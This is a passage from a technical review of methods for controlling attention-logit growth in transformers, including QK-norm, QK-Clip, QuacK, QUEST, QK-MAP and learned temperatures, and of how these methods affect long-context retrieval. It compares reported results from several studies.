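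learning rate of W_Q = τη × ||W_K at the start|| / ||W_K||

learning rate of W_K = τη × ||W_Q at the start|| / ||W_Q||

Here η is the base learning rate and τ is a constant that has to be tuned. If W_K has grown to four times its initial size, W_Q learns at a quarter of its initial rate. If token vectors have fixed length and updates have limited size, this keeps the change in any logit at each step below a constant, however large the weights become. The logits can therefore grow at most in proportion to the number of steps, whereas with a constant learning rate they can grow with the square of the number of steps.

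Anson and Aitchison compared QuacK, QK-norm and QK-Clip in models of about 1 billion parameters, trained with Muon for 5,000 steps, or about a billion tokens. They tried three base learning rates with both ordinary and latent attention.

At the lowest learning rate, 0.0003, all methods performed similarly, with QK-norm slightly ahead. At 0.003, every method did better, but QK-Clip fell behind the others, especially with latent attention. At 0.03, QK-Clip could not prevent instability, while QK-norm and QuacK remained stable. With ordinary attention, QuacK performed slightly worse than QK-norm, but it trained about 10% faster because it has no normalisation step.

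With latent attention, QuacK was the best of the methods considered practical, and it also did better than a lower fixed learning rate for the query and key matrices. However, the runs were very short. Kimi K2 used QK-Clip successfully in a far longer run, which shows that QK-Clip can work at a suitable learning rate.

### QK-norm without storing full keys

Anson and Aitchison excluded QK-norm from practical use with latent attention, but Han and colleagues showed in June 2026 that the two are compatible. RMSNorm multiplies a key by fixed gains and divides it by one number, its root mean square ρ_j. The gains can move to the query side together with W_U, so the dot product of the normalised vectors is

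q̂_i · k̂_j = (W_Uᵀ (g_k ⊙ q̂_i)) · z_j / ρ_j

When a token arrives, the model computes its full key once, stores only 1/ρ_j alongside z_j, and discards the key. The result is mathematically identical to ordinary QK-norm on the same key.

Each key head needs its own value of ρ_j. If z_j has 512 coordinates and there are eight key heads of dimension 128, the model stores eight extra numbers per token, or 1.6% more. Storing the full keys would take 1,024 numbers per token. Han and colleagues normalise the small RoPE part of the key separately, since the model stores it in full anyway. In a test with one layer as wide as DeepSeek-V3's, the extra numbers slowed text generation by 0.95% to 1.87% for contexts of 4,000 to 256,000 tokens.

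They also compared this version of QK-norm with QK-Clip in latent-attention models with 400 million parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. QK-norm had a lower training loss throughout. It averaged 46.3% accuracy on eight tasks, compared with 44.8% for QK-Clip, and did better on seven of them. In a separate test at a learning rate of 0.02, the model with QK-Clip failed after 884 steps, while the one with QK-norm kept improving.

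Both this test and Anson and Aitchison's comparison favour QK-norm over QK-Clip at high learning rates. Neither covers models close to the size of Kimi K2 or Motif 3, whose developers chose QK-Clip.

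## Ways to control logit size without discarding each token's norm

QK-Clip, σReparam and QuacK all let one token have a longer query or key than another. QK-norm removes most of these differences, and its critics argue that models need them. Two methods from 2026 are meant to stabilise attention without this loss. QUEST fixes the lengths of the keys but not the queries. QK-MAP, from Tao and colleagues, applies sine and cosine functions to each token vector before the head computes queries and keys.

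### The objection to a shared temperature

Under per-head QK-norm with scalar gains, all queries in a head share one inverse temperature β. Govindarajan and colleagues object that this forces every token to attend equally sharply. Tao and colleagues add that the length of a token's key no longer affects how much attention the token receives.

When queries and keys are normalised, tokens can still differ in how sharply they attend, because their queries have different cosines with the keys. Fixing the norms matters most for tokens with similar queries. If two normalised queries point in the unit directions u and w, their logits with any key differ by at most β||u − w||, where β is the scale that multiplies the cosines. With β = 8 and an angle of 5 degrees between the queries, the difference is at most 0.7, so the two tokens must attend almost alike. Standard attention could let one of them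 attend much more sharply by making its query ten times as long as the other's.

*Selective Attention* illustrates the need for this with the words "Hinton" and "Scientist". Their token vectors should be similar, but the name refers to one person and probably calls for more narrowly focused attention. Standard attention can provide this only with large weights. Let W be the combined query-key matrix, a and b the two token vectors, and L_a and L_b the lengths of their queries after multiplication by the key matrix. Then

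||W||₂ ≥ (L_a − L_b) / ||a − b||

If two input vectors are 0.1 apart and W must map them to vectors of lengths 10 and 2, the spectral norm of W must be at least 80. QK-norm removes the freedom to give tokens different query and key norms, but using that freedom to distinguish similar tokens requires large weights. It therefore encourages the weight growth that QK-norm is meant to make harmless.

The objection is also weaker for models that normalise across all the heads of a layer at once, since a token can still have a long query in one head and a short one in another. A model trained with QK-norm can also learn to encode in the directions of its queries and keys what it would otherwise encode in their lengths. Dehghankar and Asudeh criticise search methods that normalise the keys of a finished model, because this discards a signal the model produced. This criticism does not automatically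 apply to normalisation during training, when the model can still adapt.

### Normalising only the keys

QUEST divides each key by its length, leaves the queries alone and drops the factor 1/√d_k:

s_ij = q_i · k_j / ||k_j|| = ||q_i|| cos θ_ij

Under QUEST, the query norm is the inverse temperature of the row, and the ranking of the keys depends only on their cosine with the query. In the earlier example with a query of norm 2, key B (cosine 0.4) got more weight than key A (cosine 0.9) because B was longer. With QUEST, A scores 1.8 and B scores 0.8, so A gets 73% of the weight. For B to get more weight, its cosine with the query would have to increase.

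QUEST sets no fixed limit on the logits, since a query of norm 1,000 still allows logits of 1,000. It relies on breaking the feedback between queries and keys. With g_ij again the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit, the gradient on a query is

∂L/∂q_i = Σ_j g_ij k_j / ||k_j||

The length of the gradient on a query is at most the sum of the |g_ij|, however long the raw keys become. As under QK-norm, the gradient on a raw key changes only the key's direction.

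A logit can grow much faster when both of its factors can grow than when one is fixed. In a simplified case, the logit is the product of two numbers, q and k, both starting at 1, and the loss always falls by one unit per unit of logit. Under gradient flow, each number grows at a rate equal to the other, so both reach 148 at time 5 and the logit is about 22,000. If k stays at 1, q and the logit reach only 6 in the same time. In a real attention head, growth slows in both cases as attention sharpens.

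Normalising only the queries would also break this loop. Govindarajan and colleagues tested this option, which they call QNorm, but preferred QUEST because a key with a large norm can draw attention away from other tokens across many queries. Training with standard attention crashed after about 20,000 steps in the image classifier where fixing the key norms steadied the queries.

QUEST normalises keys, so it has the same difficulty with latent attention as QK-norm, and the solution from Han and colleagues, storing one number per key, should work for it too. Normalising queries doesn't cause this difficulty, because the model computes the current query in full anyway. *MLAfication* (2026), which converts existing models to latent attention, therefore keeps query normalisation unchanged.

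### A toy task with a misleading pattern

Govindarajan and colleagues built a small task to show how growing keys can trap a model in a bad solution. Each input is a sequence of vectors, each containing ten real numbers and a label from one of ten classes. The model must find the one vector that holds the answer and output its label.

The answer vector can be identified by its real numbers, which come from a different distribution than the independent, variance-1 numbers in ordinary vectors. In about half the training examples, the answer vector also lies close to one fixed vector b. A model can learn to look for b instead, which is easier but works only for those examples. The answer's position is somewhat predictable too.

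The researchers trained one-layer, single-head transformers with six learning rates, five weight-decay settings, and several initialisations and versions of the data. They counted a run as successful if both training and test accuracy exceeded 90%. QUEST succeeded in 58% of runs, while QK-norm succeeded in about 0% and often did no better than chance. In failed runs with standard attention or QNorm, the keys of answer vectors near b kept growing in length. The keys of other answer vectors remained about as long as those of ordinary vectors, so the model had learned only the misleading pattern.

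Govindarajan and colleagues attribute the failure of QK-norm to the loss of information about vector length. Length does carry part of the signal in this task. The answer's ten numbers are drawn with covariance SSᵀ, where S is a 10 × 10 matrix of standard normal entries, so their expected squared length is about 100, compared with 10 for an ordinary vector. The answer vector is thus typically about three times as long as the others. In the published pseudocode, the head computes its keys from the input before LayerNorm, so the keys directly reflect this difference in length.

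This handicaps QK-norm, but QUEST also discards key length. It keeps only query length, which carries no information about the input in this task. The model classifies from an added summary token, and in a one-layer transformer that token's query is the same for every input. The query's norm is therefore a single learned number, like a scalar gain in QK-norm, so QK-norm could represent every attention pattern that QUEST uses to solve the task. The gap between 58% and 0% must come from how the two methods train, perhaps from the scale's starting value or how fast it changes, so it does not support the objection about expressiveness.

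### Results on images and text

The ImageNet experiments test the objection more directly because their queries differ between tokens and images. Govindarajan and colleagues trained ViT-Tiny, a small image classifier, for 300 epochs and averaged the results of three runs of each version.

| Attention | Query lengths | Key lengths | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Free | Free | 72.6% |
| QNorm | Fixed | Free | 72.7% |
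| QUEST | Free | Fixed | 73.4% |
| QK-norm, one scalar per head | Fixed | Fixed | 72.5% |
| QK-norm, gain per coordinate, shared across heads | Fixed before gains | Fixed before gains | 71.6% |
| QK-norm, gain per coordinate in each head | Fixed before gains | Fixed before gains | 71.9% |

A more detailed table in the same paper gives 71.9% instead of 71.6% for the version with shared gains. The standard deviation across runs was below 0.2 points for the versions in that table, so QUEST's lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

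Letting query lengths vary added 0.9 points when key lengths were fixed, as the objection implies, but made no difference when key lengths could also vary. Key lengths may partly substitute for query lengths, since a head can sharpen attention throughout an image by making all of that image's keys longer.

Expressiveness cannot explain all the differences in the table, though. QK-norm with a separate gain for every coordinate of every head can reproduce the version with one scalar per head by setting the gains within each head equal, yet it scored 0.6 points lower. Something about training must have lowered its accuracy, and training could also explain part of the gap between QK-norm and QUEST.

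For larger models, QUEST's advantage depended on the training recipe. DeiT-3 is newer than DeiT, with more stable training and stronger data augmentation.

| Model | Recipe | Standard | QK-norm | QUEST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | DeiT, 100 epochs | Crashed | 79.0% | 79.7% |
| ViT-Large | DeiT, 100 epochs | Crashed | 72.5% | 74.9% |
| ViT-Base | DeiT-3, 420 epochs | 82.7% | Not tested | 83.2% |
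| ViT-Large | DeiT-3, 420 epochs | 83.9% | Not tested | 84.1% |
| ViT-Huge | DeiT-3, 420 epochs | 83.2% | Not tested | 83.4% |

QUEST trained stably where standard attention crashed, and it also remained stable at higher learning rates in the smaller ViT-Small. With the better training recipe, its lead over standard attention shrank to 0.2 to 0.5 points, and the paper doesn't report how much results varied across runs for these models.

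QUEST also spread attention more evenly over the objects in an image. Govindarajan and colleagues mapped the image regions behind each of ViT-Base's classifications and compared them with the objects' labelled locations. The overlap was 35.5% with standard attention and 53.5% with QUEST. This fits the idea that a few long keys can take most of the attention, although the comparison did not measure key lengths.

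The differences were small when the researchers trained language models on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. In models with 90 million parameters, test perplexity was 28.85 for standard attention, 28.69 for QNorm, 28.62 for QK-norm and 28.48 for QUEST. QUEST also had lower perplexity than standard attention in models with 44 million and 151 million parameters, by about 0.1 and 0.3 respectively.

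### Turning length into phase

QK-MAP leaves the queries and keys unnormalised and changes the vector that enters W_Q and W_K. For a token vector x of dimension D, it computes

Φ(x) = (cos(Px + b), sin(Px + b))

where P is a learned matrix with m = D/2 rows, b is a learned vector, and the cosine and sine act on each coordinate separately. The head then uses q = W_Q Φ(x) and k = W_K Φ(x), followed by RoPE as usual. Queries and keys share the same map, and the values still come from x.

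The map has two useful properties. Since cos² + sin² = 1 for each of the m phases, Φ(x) always has norm √m, however long x is. And if x = r u for a fixed direction u, the features change with r at the rate

||∂Φ/∂r|| = ||P u||

This rate is the same at every input norm r, whereas with RMSNorm it falls as 1/r³ when r is large. A token's input norm thus changes the direction of its features without changing the features' norm.

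Suppose the two phases are r and 1.5r. At r = 1, the features are (0.54, 0.07, 0.84, 1.00), and at r = 2 they are (−0.42, −0.99, 0.91, 0.14). Both vectors have norm √2, but they point in very different directions. The features from the first phase alone repeat every time r grows by 2π, while the full set repeats only after 4π. If the ratio of the two phase speeds is irrational, the full set never repeats exactly.

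The fixed feature norm also bounds the logits:

|s_ij| ≤ m ||W_Q||₂ ||W_K||₂ / √d_k

With QK-MAP, long token vectors can no longer produce large logits, but large weights still can, because the map doesn't prevent W_Q and W_K from growing together. In most transformers, including those that Tao and colleagues trained, an RMSNorm already limits the length of x before it reaches the head. With unit gains in that layer, ||x||² is about D, so standard attention satisfies the same bound with D in place of m, and QK-MAP only halves it.

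The earlier RMSNorm removes most differences in the length of x, so QK-MAP has little of that variation left to preserve. W_Q and W_K can still produce queries and keys of different lengths under QK-MAP, but they can also do so in standard attention, so QK-MAP's advantage over standard attention must come from something else.

### Training results for QK-MAP

Tao and colleagues trained language models at five sizes with the same data, seeds and training schedule for each method. They made the feed-forward layers slightly narrower in the QK-MAP models to keep the number of parameters nearly equal. The models in this comparison also add x, multiplied by a learned coefficient that starts at zero, to Φ(x). The table gives validation loss in nats, averaged over several text collections.

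| Parameters | Training tokens | Standard | QK-norm | QK-MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 million | 2 billion | 4.19 | 4.10 | 3.98 |
| 370 million | 4 billion | 3.54 | 3.52 | 3.45 |
| 760 million | 8 billion | 3.16 | 3.16 | 3.13 |
| 1 billion | 10 billion | 3.09 | 3.09 | 3.07 |
| 7 billion | 20 billion | 2.89 | 2.90 | 2.86 |

QK-MAP had the lowest loss at every size. Its lead over the next-best method fell from 0.12 nats in the smallest model to 0.02 at 1 billion parameters. At 7 billion, the lead was 0.03 nats, or about 3% lower perplexity. That largest model was trained on fewer than three tokens per parameter, far below the commonly recommended 20 or so, so QK-MAP's lead there may reflect faster early learning more than a lasting advantage.

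Average accuracy on eight question-answering and reasoning tasks was less consistent across model sizes. QK-norm was best at 190 million parameters and standard attention at 760 million. QK-MAP led by less than 0.1 percentage points at 370 million and 1 billion. At 7 billion, QK-MAP scored 56.8%, compared with 55.9% for standard attention and 55.5% for QK-norm.

QK-MAP also ranked first at all 16 checkpoints taken near the end of the 7-billion-parameter runs. These checkpoints span less than 1% of training, so they are nearly the same model and cannot replace runs with other seeds. QK-MAP's lead over standard attention averaged 0.45 points across them, but it was 0.89 points at the checkpoint used in the main comparison, close to the largest lead of the 16.

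Since standard attention completed training at every size, these runs do not show whether QK-MAP would prevent the failures that led developers to adopt QK-norm. Testing that would require higher learning rates or much longer training.

The source of the lower loss is also uncertain. When Tao and colleagues exchanged query norms between passages head by head, the loss of a QK-MAP model rose by only 0.018 nats, about a tenth of the increase under standard attention. The model evidently relies little on differences in query norm, so its lower loss is unlikely to come from better use of the norm as a per-token temperature.

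QK-MAP also makes queries and keys nonlinear functions of the token vector, which may help by itself. Karbevski (2026), in *Beyond Linearity in Attention Projections*, replaced W_Q with a small nonlinear network of about the same size in a 124-million-parameter language model. Validation loss fell from 2.944 to 2.874. Widening the feed-forward layers lowered it only to 2.917, although this added 12.5% to the parameters outside the embeddings. Karbevski used one seed and trained the best nonlinear model at six times the baseline's learning rate, so the size of this effect is uncertain too.

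A further control could separate the two explanations by giving every token vector the same length before applying the periodic map. This would keep the nonlinearity but remove the information about magnitude. If the loss stayed as low, preserving magnitude would not be the reason for the gain.

### Conflicting comparisons of QUEST and QK-norm

Tao and colleagues also tested QUEST independently. They trained models with 190 million parameters on general text and measured perplexity on a sample from WikiText-103. The next table shows their results beside those of Govindarajan and colleagues, who trained on WikiText-103 itself. Only differences within a column are meaningful, because the two studies used different training data and evaluation methods.

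| Attention | Trained on WikiText-103, 90 million parameters | Trained on general text, 190 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.85 | 122.8 |
| QK-norm | 28.62 | 111.8 |
| QUEST | 28.48 | 116.1 |
| QK-MAP | Not tested | 95.6 |

Both groups found QUEST better than standard attention, but they disagree on whether it beats QK-norm. QUEST's loss was 0.005 nats lower than QK-norm's in its developers' test and 0.038 nats higher in Tao and colleagues' test. The second gap is larger, but it comes from one training run per method and about 28,000 tokens of text.

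The two groups also used different kinds of QK-norm. Govindarajan and colleagues normalised each head separately, while Tao and colleagues used the less restrictive whole-layer version. QUEST may therefore have an advantage over per-head QK-norm but not over whole-layer QK-norm. Testing QUEST and both kinds of QK-norm in the same language model, with several seeds and learning rates, would settle this. No other group appears to have published a test of QK-MAP.

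### Learning the temperature directly

A model can also compute a separate temperature for each token, so that it no longer has to encode the temperature in the query's norm. The idea predates most work on QK-norm. *Learning When to Concentrate or Divert Attention* (2018) added a learned temperature to a translation system to adjust how sharply the system attended when producing each word.

*Selective Attention* multiplies each query by

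τ = 1 + σ(α) log n + tanh(f(x))

where n is the token's position, α is a learned number, σ is the sigmoid function, which lies between 0 and 1, and f is a small learned function of the token vector. The last term lets two tokens at the same position have different temperatures. At the first position, τ can range from 0 to 2. The method leaves the keys alone because scaling them separately could change which one a query ranks first.

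As the theory predicts, a Pythia language model trained from scratch with a separate learned temperature had sharper attention than one with standard attention, even though the norm of its combined query-key matrix was about a third as large. The study measured sharpness with 1/(n Σ a_j²), the fraction of tokens attended to if they share the weight equally, which averaged 0.26 with the learned temperature and 0.39 without. It also reports better accuracy on language benchmarks.

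This suggests that a simple change could answer the objection to QK-norm. Each query would be multiplied by a bounded, learned temperature after normalisation, which would cancel the temperature if it were applied earlier. With unit gains, a head dimension of 64 and a temperature of at most 2, no logit could exceed 16. *Selective Attention* tested GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and Llama 3, none of which uses QK-norm, so its results do not show how well the combination would work.

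*Learning to Focus* (2025) computes a learned temperature from the token vectors but averages it over all tokens, so it adapts to the layer and the input but not to individual tokens. It also restricts the temperature to a fixed range, because without limits the value drifted and performance worsened.

In *WorldRoPE* (2026), a method for attention across several camera views, learning a temperature for each key token raised the images' signal-to-noise ratio only from 26.30 to 26.33 dB. Deriving the temperature from the model's uncertainty about depth raised it to 26.75 dB. That version also sets a separate temperature for each rotation frequency, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from using depth uncertainty. Both kinds of temperature apply to keys, so they are closer to key norms than to the query temperatures that QK-norm removes.

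## Norms, normalisation and long contexts

The same query and key norms can give sharp attention in a short text and diffuse attention in a long one, because every extra token adds a competitor to the softmax. Suppose all the logits in a row of n tokens lie between −B and B. A token gets the largest possible weight when its own logit is B and all the others are −B:

a_max = 1 / (1 + (n − 1) e^(−2B))

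| Tokens | Largest weight, B = 4 | Largest weight, B = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.74 | above 0.999 |
| 32,768 | 0.08 | 0.996 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.003 | 0.89 |

For one token to get half the attention, 2B must be at least ln(n − 1). Each tenfold increase in length therefore widens the required logit gap by about 2.3. If the angles between queries and keys stay the same, the product of their norms has to grow roughly as log n.

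Per-head QK-norm with unit gains sets B = 8 in a head of dimension 64. The largest possible logit gap is then 16, which is enough to concentrate attention on one key among 32,768 tokens, but only if that key is perfectly aligned with the query and all the others point directly away from it. If the other keys are perpendicular to the query, their logits are 0, the gap is 8, and the aligned key gets only 8% of the attention. In a head of dimension 128 it would get 71%. Larger gains raise these shares.

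### Why attention with bounded logits must disperse

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, by Veličković and colleagues, proves a general version of this limit. Let δ be the difference between the largest and smallest logits in a row. Every weight then satisfies

e^(−δ)/n ≤ a_j ≤ e^δ/n

If δ stays below some constant as n grows, all the weights shrink in proportion to 1/n. The main theorem shows that this condition holds in a transformer with a finite vocabulary. The input token vectors lie in a closed, bounded region. Feed-forward layers are continuous, so they map this region to another closed, bounded region. Attention outputs weighted averages of the values, which stay within the values' convex hull. The queries and keys in every layer are therefore bounded, however long the text is. RoPE doesn't change this, because rotations preserve norms.

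The constant can be very large, so the theorem doesn't predict the length at which a given model's attention becomes too spread out. It also applies only to heads that can attend to the whole text. A head with a sliding window attends only to the most recent few thousand tokens, so the number of tokens sharing its attention never exceeds the window size.

*Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) shows that attention weights disperse even if another smooth positive function replaces the exponential. As long as the logits are bounded and the function does not depend on n, dividing by the sum leaves every weight of order 1/n. For softmax, the paper gives the upper limit on each weight as exp(2||q|| ||k||/√d_k)/n, where ||k|| must be the largest key norm in the row. Longer query and key vectors raise this limit and so delay dispersion, but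 for any fixed norms the limit still falls to zero as n grows.

Veličković and colleagues measured the spread δ in two of Google's Gemma models, using about 4,000 tokens of program code as input. In the 2-billion-parameter model, δ averaged 5.7 across heads and reached a maximum of 14.8. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it averaged 5.8 and reached 32.7. Among 4,000 tokens, a head with a spread of 5.7 can give one token at most 7% of the attention, while a head with a spread of 14.8 can give it over 99%.

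They also prove that sharp attention needs large weights. With the factor 1/√d_k included, their bound is

δ ≤ 2 ||W_Q||₂ ||W_K||₂ ||x_i|| max_j ||x_j|| / √d_k

Normalisation layers fix the lengths of the token vectors, so a head in a standard transformer can raise this limit only by enlarging W_Q and W_K. Long contexts therefore favour larger weights, but this weight growth can destabilise training.

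### Adjusting the temperature after training

To observe dispersion, Veličković and colleagues trained a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16 items. Its accuracy was 98.6% on sets of 16, but fell to 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384. Setting the temperature to zero would restore full sharpness, but the head would then select the wrong item whenever that item had the highest logit.

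Their alternative, adaptive temperature, first computes the ordinary attention weights and their entropy H. It then multiplies the logits by

β = −1.791 + 4.917H − 2.3H² + 0.481H³ − 0.037H⁴

and applies the softmax again. The coefficients come from a fit to cases in which the largest item had not received the top logit. The method never makes attention more diffuse, so it ignores any β below 1.

Accuracy rose to 57.7% on sets of 1,024 and 14.0% on sets of 16,384. The gains were statistically significant but small, probably because of how the factor varies with entropy. It is 2.1 at 2 nats and 2.4 at 4 nats, but it falls below 1 at about 6 nats, so the method leaves the most diffuse rows unchanged. Even a constant factor of 2.4 would eventually be too small, since the required gap keeps growing with log n.

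The method worked better when a model could adapt to it. Fine-tuning Gemma 2B on thirty algorithmic tasks with adaptive temperature gave better results on nearly all of them than fine-tuning without it.

### Scaling the logits with length

A more direct remedy is to multiply the logits by a factor that grows with n. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) calls the flattening of attention in long texts attention fading, and counters it by multiplying every logit by λ ln n, where λ is learned. *TabICLv2* (2026), which describes a model for tabular data, notes that each head learns its own λ. YaRN, which extends the context of models with RoPE, instead sets the temperature for each length by a fixed rule.

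If the top logit leads all the others by a gap g before the scaling, its weight afterwards is

1 / (1 + (n − 1) n^(−λg))

With log n scaling, the top token's share of attention grows with context length if λg is above 1 and shrinks if λg is below 1. For λ = 0.5 and a gap of g = 3, the top token gets 97% of the attention among 1,024 tokens and 99.5% among 32,768. With g = 1, its share falls from 3% to 0.5%.

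Models trained with Scalable-Softmax from the start generalised best to longer texts, but switching to it after training also helped somewhat. *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) tested Scalable-Softmax with several kinds of position encoding, on the task of retrieving a passkey from texts longer than those in training. Scalable-Softmax improved retrieval with almost all of the encodings.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, used a simplified transformer to give a theoretical reason for the logarithm. If the inverse temperature grows too slowly with context length n, all tokens collapse to a single direction, as in rank collapse, while if it grows too fast, attention approaches the identity and tokens stop exchanging information. The boundary is at log n, and they take this to justify the scaling in YaRN and in Alibaba's Qwen models.

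Later work shows that log n scaling is not universal. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (Bruno, Chen and colleagues, 2026) models the keys as random points on a sphere in d dimensions, with a fixed query. The softmax gives similar weights only to keys whose cosines with the query are within about 1/β of each other. Near the query, the expected number of keys in such a window is proportional to n β^(−(d−1)/2). If this number grows with n, attention averages over more and more keys, and if it shrinks to zero, the nearest key gets all the attention. The number stays constant when β grows as n^(2/(d−1)), and then a few keys near the query share the attention.

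If the scores are instead independent Gaussian variables with standard deviation σ, the highest of n scores is about σ√(2 ln n) above the mean. Its attention weight matches the combined weight of all the others when βσ = √(2 ln n), so β only has to grow as the square root of log n.

The table compares how much β must increase when a text grows from 1,024 to 32,768 tokens.

| Competing scores | Growth of β | Increase |
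|---|---|---|
| One token leads all others by a fixed margin | log n | 1.50 times |
| Independent Gaussian scores | √(log n) | 1.22 times |
| Keys uniform on a sphere, d = 64 | n^(2/63) | 1.12 times |
| Keys uniform on a sphere, d = 5 | n^(1/2) | 5.66 times |

Bruno and colleagues conclude that the right scale depends on the geometry of the competing scores. If the keys lie on a surface with few dimensions, the scale depends on the dimension of that surface, so a head of dimension 64 could need much stronger scaling than the third row implies. That row also describes a limit that real texts don't reach, in which the nearest keys are very close to the query. Among 32,768 random keys in 64 dimensions, the nearest has a cosine of only about 0.5 with the query. Bruno and colleagues checked their results in simulations, not in trained models.

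A model with QK-norm can also use length scaling if it applies the scaling factor after the normalisation. The bound on the logits then grows with the length of the text.

### Long-context scores with QK-norm

The first direct evidence that QK-norm harms long-context use came from *Rope to Nope and Back Again*, by Yang, Venkitesh and colleagues at Cohere (2025). They trained three models with 8 billion parameters on 750 billion tokens each: one with RoPE, one with RoPE and LayerNorm on the queries and keys, and one with no explicit position encoding (NoPE). After fine-tuning on texts of up to 65,536 tokens, each model had to find a "needle", a sentence hidden in a long document.

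The models with and without QK-norm performed almost equally on ordinary benchmarks, scoring 48.2% and 48.6% respectively on the knowledge test MMLU. At 65,536 tokens, however, the model with QK-norm scored 7.93 out of 10 on the needle-in-a-haystack test, compared with 9.82 for plain RoPE and 9.03 for NoPE.

Yang and colleagues also measured how attention from the tokens at the end of the prompt was distributed. In all three models, the share on the needle fell as the text grew, as the dispersion results predict. The model with QK-norm had the smallest share on the needle, a much smaller share on the first ten tokens than the other models, and a larger share on irrelevant text. Yang and colleagues argue that removing the vectors' lengths brings the logits closer together and flattens attention, and they left QK-norm out of their final design. Raschka reports in *qk norm* hearing from a developer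 that Cohere dropped it from another model, Tiny Aya, for similar reasons. Both decisions were made at Cohere, so they are not independent evidence.

Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Cracks in the Foundation*. They trained 26 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same 140 billion tokens, then on 10 billion tokens of longer texts of up to 64K tokens. The models differ in normalisation, sliding windows, pretraining length and how many query heads share a key. The main measure is HELMET, a benchmark that includes retrieval, question answering and learning from examples in the prompt.

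OLMo 3 combines QK-norm with post-sublayer norm, which normalises the output of each attention or feed-forward block. Replacing both with pre-norm, which normalises the input, raised the HELMET score at 32K tokens by 6 points. Adding both to the Llama 3 design lowered the score by 3.8 points. Both comparisons change QK-norm and the placement of the block norm together, but other models in the set help to separate their effects.

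| Design | Norm placement | QK-norm | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Before block | No | 57.8 | 54.5 | 52.4 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3 | Before block | Yes | 59.4 | 55.5 | 51.4 | 42.4 |
| Llama 3 | After block | Yes | 58.2 | 53.0 | 48.5 | 39.6 |
| OLMo 3 | Before block | No | 59.6 | 57.4 | 53.7 | 47.8 |
| OLMo 3 | Before block | Yes | 57.2 | 51.5 | 46.3 | 39.1 |
| OLMo 3 | After block | Yes | 58.4 | 52.5 | 47.5 | 41.1 |

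With pre-norm throughout, QK-norm lowered performance at 32K by 7.4 points in the OLMo design but only 1.0 in the Llama design, where moving the norm lowered it by a further 2.9. Bertsch and colleagues attribute the vast majority of the difference to QK-norm, but at 32K that holds only for the OLMo design.

The effect of length is clearer. In the Llama design, QK-norm was slightly better at 8K and 16K, slightly worse at 32K and 6.0 points worse at 64K. In the OLMo design, its deficit grew from 2.4 points at 8K to 8.7 at 64K. We would expect this pattern if QK-norm limits sharpness and longer texts need sharper attention. On RULER, a set of synthetic retrieval tasks, QK-norm lowered scores at 64K by 5.3 points in the Llama design and 7.8 in the OLMo design.

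Chance could account for the smaller differences. Four pairs of models in the set differ only in their random initialisation, and within each pair the HELMET scores differ by 1.2 to 4.5 points at 32K and by 1.1 to 4.8 at 64K. The 3.8-point drop for Llama is within both ranges, but the losses from QK-norm at 64K are larger.

Bertsch and colleagues tried post-sublayer norm without QK-norm, but training always diverged before 140 billion tokens, so that combination is missing from the comparison. A developer who wants post-sublayer norm therefore can't simply leave out QK-norm, at least in this training setup.

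In the OLMo design with post-sublayer norm, normalising each head separately scored 0.6 points lower than normalising the whole layer at 32K but 2.3 points higher at 64K, so the comparison shows no clear difference. In theory, the per-head version should do more harm because it removes more information about the lengths of the query and key vectors. The harm from QK-norm also seems to depend on the rest of the design. The lowest score, 29.9 at 32K, came from a model that combined per-head QK-norm with sliding windows and shared keys.

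Across the 26 models, the average result on 16 short benchmarks explained only 17% of the variation in HELMET scores, and the training loss explained 29%. Tests on short texts would therefore have missed most of the differences in HELMET scores, and the low losses that QK-norm achieved in earlier comparisons are weak evidence of its effect on long texts.

### Does QK-norm raise or lower entropy?

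Bertsch and colleagues cite Yang and colleagues as finding that QK-norm raised attention entropy, but it lowered entropy in Bertsch and colleagues' own models. Both groups found that QK-norm weakened attention sinks and reduced attention to the needle in needle-in-a-haystack tests. Their measurements differ in several ways.

| | Yang and colleagues | Bertsch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Prompts with a hidden needle | 100 books, reports and other long documents |
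| Tokens that attend | The question and answer at the end | Tokens at positions 1K, 4K, 16K and 32K |
| Tokens counted as the sink | First 10 | First 100 |
| Training | 750 billion tokens, then fine-tuning | 140 billion tokens, then 10 billion of longer texts |

Any of these differences could matter, and the two findings need not conflict even for the same text. If the first token gets a share p of the attention and the entropy among the other tokens is H_rest, the total entropy is

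H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + (1 − p) H_rest

A weaker sink gives more weight to H_rest, so total entropy can rise or fall depending on how attention is spread across the other tokens. Three invented heads illustrate this.

| Head | Share of first token | Rest spread evenly over | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 4,000 tokens | 3.99 |
| B | 20% | 30 tokens | 3.22 |
| C | 20% | 4,000 tokens | 7.14 |

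Adding QK-norm to a model could weaken a head's attention sink while either lowering or raising its entropy. Bertsch and colleagues found a weaker sink with lower entropy, while higher entropy would fit the flatter attention that Yang and colleagues describe. Measuring the entropy without the first tokens would show which change took place.

When measured on the same texts and positions, average entropy can show how widely a model spreads its attention, but not whether it attends to the right tokens. Averaging over heads can also hide the few that retrieve information.

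This helps to explain why entropy has no consistent relation to retrieval. In *Understanding the RoPE Extensions of Long-Context LLMs* (2024), Llama 2 made more errors on needle-in-a-haystack tests where its attention entropy was higher. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026) found that, in models that mix attention with and without RoPE, the part without RoPE had higher entropy but was better at locating information. Among the 26 models of Bertsch and colleagues, high entropy and strong sinks both correlated with better long-context scores. But QK-norm reduced entropy, sink strength and scores, so the correlation doesn't show that entropy or sinks cause good retrieval.

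The share of attention on the needle is a more relevant measure, but it doesn't establish the mechanism either. In the same models, QK-norm consistently reduced this share while the model read the prompt, yet the share correlated at most slightly with the benchmark scores. During answer generation, Bertsch and colleagues saw little difference between the models in the heads that retrieve information, perhaps because the models were too weak for such heads to stand out.

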